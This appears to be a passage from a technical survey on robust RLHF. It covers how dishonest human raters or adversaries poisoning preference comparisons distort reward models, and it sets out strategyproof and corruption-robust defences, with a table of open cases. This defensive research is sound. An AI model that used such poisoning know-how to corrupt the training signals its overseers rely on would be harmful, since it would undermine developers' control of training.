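Developers often train language models on human judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater poisons the reward model's training data. Robust aggregation of the policy gradients cannot correct this, because every honest machine computes its gradient from the same corrupted reward.

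*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under existing methods, a single rater out of $k$ who misreports preferences can badly distort the policy. It also proves that any method that removes the incentive to lie must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best policy. The paper's compromise, which uses a median over raters, nearly removes this incentive and approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, provided the data cover enough of the possible behaviour.

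These raters lie to get a policy they prefer, whereas a Byzantine rater may lie for any reason. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the Byzantine case by letting an adversary corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons. Its guarantees cover training on a dataset collected in advance, but not training in which the policy keeps generating new answers for people to rate.

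### Combinations without a proof

The table sets out what the theorems in this section cover and what they leave open:

| Condition | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | Policy gradients reach a nearly stationary point if the policy is smooth and its derivatives are bounded | A good final policy for general deep networks; any error bound for deep Q-learning |
| Differing environments | Agents that see different parts of one environment | Agents whose rewards or transitions differ |
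| Shared environments | A centrally planned team with finitely many states and actions | Deep networks; agents that learn separately; agents that both act harmfully and send false updates |
| Learned rewards | A limited share of corrupted comparisons in a fixed dataset | Dishonest raters together with Byzantine agents that train the policy |

No proof could fully restore Maity and Mitra's guarantee when the agents' environments differ. In an environment with one state and one action, each agent's Q-value is its average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. If honest agents have different average rewards, the server faces the same problem as in the example of the ten workers who sent zeros and ones, and an error remains however much data the agents collect.
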